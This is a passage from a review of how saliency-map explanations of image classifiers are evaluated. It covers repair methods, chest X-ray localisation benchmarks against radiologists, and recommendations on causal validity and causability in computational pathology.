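|---|---|---|---|---|
| Squares, two rare groups | 51.1 | 79.6 | 86.8 | 94.5 |
| Smiling, two rare groups | 51.3 | 68.7 | 57.0 | 79.6 |
| Breast tissue, one rare group | 75.4 | 75.1 | 75.8 | 75.4 |
| Ovarian follicles | 72.5 | 79.8 | 68.8 | 83.9 |

On the follicle images, a repair based on SpRAy's labels made the network worse. CFKD, which does not use attribution maps, performed best on three of these four tasks. However, Bender helped develop CFKD, and its teacher was a network trained on balanced data, used in place of a human expert. The scores are also noisy, because the validation sets for the first three tasks contained only two images from each rare group. The scores measure the repaired models, so a poor score can come from the labels, the repair method or the settings as easily as from the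 original maps.

### Chest X-rays and radiologists

Medical studies usually compare maps with regions that experts have drawn, but a mismatch could come from either the map or the model. Delzer and Bender recount a case in which a network for detecting pneumonia on chest X-rays relied on markers that differed between hospitals. A faithful map of that network would highlight the markers and match radiologists' drawings poorly, while a map that highlighted the lungs would match them better but misrepresent what the network used.

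*Assessing the Trustworthiness of Saliency Maps for Localizing Abnormalities in Medical Imaging* (Arun et al., 2021) ran four checks on eight methods, including the plain gradient, integrated gradients, guided backpropagation and Grad-CAM. The checks used chest X-rays with collapsed lungs (pneumothorax) and with pneumonia, and every method failed at least one.

For localisation, they measured the area under the precision-recall curve, which is high if the top-scoring pixels lie inside the experts' markings and cover them. They compared the maps with networks trained specifically to mark the disease:

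| Condition | Range over the eight methods | Network trained to mark the disease |
|---|---|---|
| Pneumothorax | 0.024 to 0.224 | 0.404 |
| Pneumonia | 0.160 to 0.519 | 0.596 |

The specialised networks were trained on experts' markings, while the classifiers were trained only on whether the disease was present. The gap is a good reason to use a specialised network to locate disease, but it is weak evidence that the maps misrepresent the classifiers.

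The weight randomisation test tests the maps more directly, though Binder and colleagues' objections to it apply here too. Five of the eight methods failed it on the pneumothorax dataset and two failed it on the pneumonia dataset, so passing on one dataset does not guarantee that a method will pass on another.

The other two checks compared maps from separately trained networks, either with the same architecture (repeatability) or with different ones (reproducibility). Most methods were less consistent than the specialised networks. A hospital that retrains its model every year would have reason to worry if the explanations changed each time, although faithful maps should differ when two classifiers reach the same diagnosis from different evidence.

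*Benchmarking saliency methods for chest X-ray interpretation* (Saporta et al., 2022) added a comparison with human performance. One group of radiologists outlined the abnormalities, and a separate group marked the same images to measure human agreement. All seven saliency methods matched the outlines significantly less well than the second group did. Grad-CAM was generally the best of the seven, the reverse of its ranking in the rendered scenes.

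The gap between Grad-CAM and the radiologists was widest for small abnormalities and complicated shapes. Grad-CAM's coarse grid of scores would produce this pattern even if the network had used exactly the right region, so the method probably accounts for some of the gap. But Grad-CAM agreed better with the radiologists when the network was more confident, which suggests that the model also contributes, perhaps because an uncertain network uses scattered evidence. Arras and colleagues saw the same link in their rendered scenes, where LRP's mass accuracy rose from 0.85 to 0.90 on the most confident answers.

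### Recommendations for computational pathology

Innani, You and colleagues (2026), in *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI) in Computational Pathology*, distinguish causal validity from causability, which these comparisons do not separate. An explanation has causal validity if changing the highlighted tissue changes the model's prediction. It has causability if it helps a pathologist reach a clinically meaningful understanding, which experts judge against established criteria. A map that highlights the edge of a slide has low causability, but it may have perfect causal validity if the model uses the edge.

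Innani and colleagues write that clinical trust requires both. This is a sensible standard for approving a model together with its explanations, but it should not be used to choose the attribution method, because it would count against a method that correctly showed a model relying on slide edges.

Innani and colleagues suggest deletion and insertion tests and ROAR as evidence for causal validity. ROAR is poorly suited to this because it tests a retrained network instead of the one used in the clinic. Deletion tests keep the original network but must fill in the removed regions with something, and Innani and colleagues warn that a tissue slide with part of it blacked out no longer looks like tissue.

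They recommend choosing methods to suit the clinical question instead of looking for a single best one, and they do not consider explanations necessary in every case. A panel of 37 experts convened by the European Society for Medical Oncology classed reliable reference labels, performance and generalisability as essential for AI-based biomarkers, but explainability only as recommended. Innani and colleagues take a middle position, in which explanations mainly help to build trust in new tools, high-stakes decisions and regulatory review. Trust alone is a doubtful goal, though, because some participants in the 2020 user study recommended a faulty model even when they were shown its maps.
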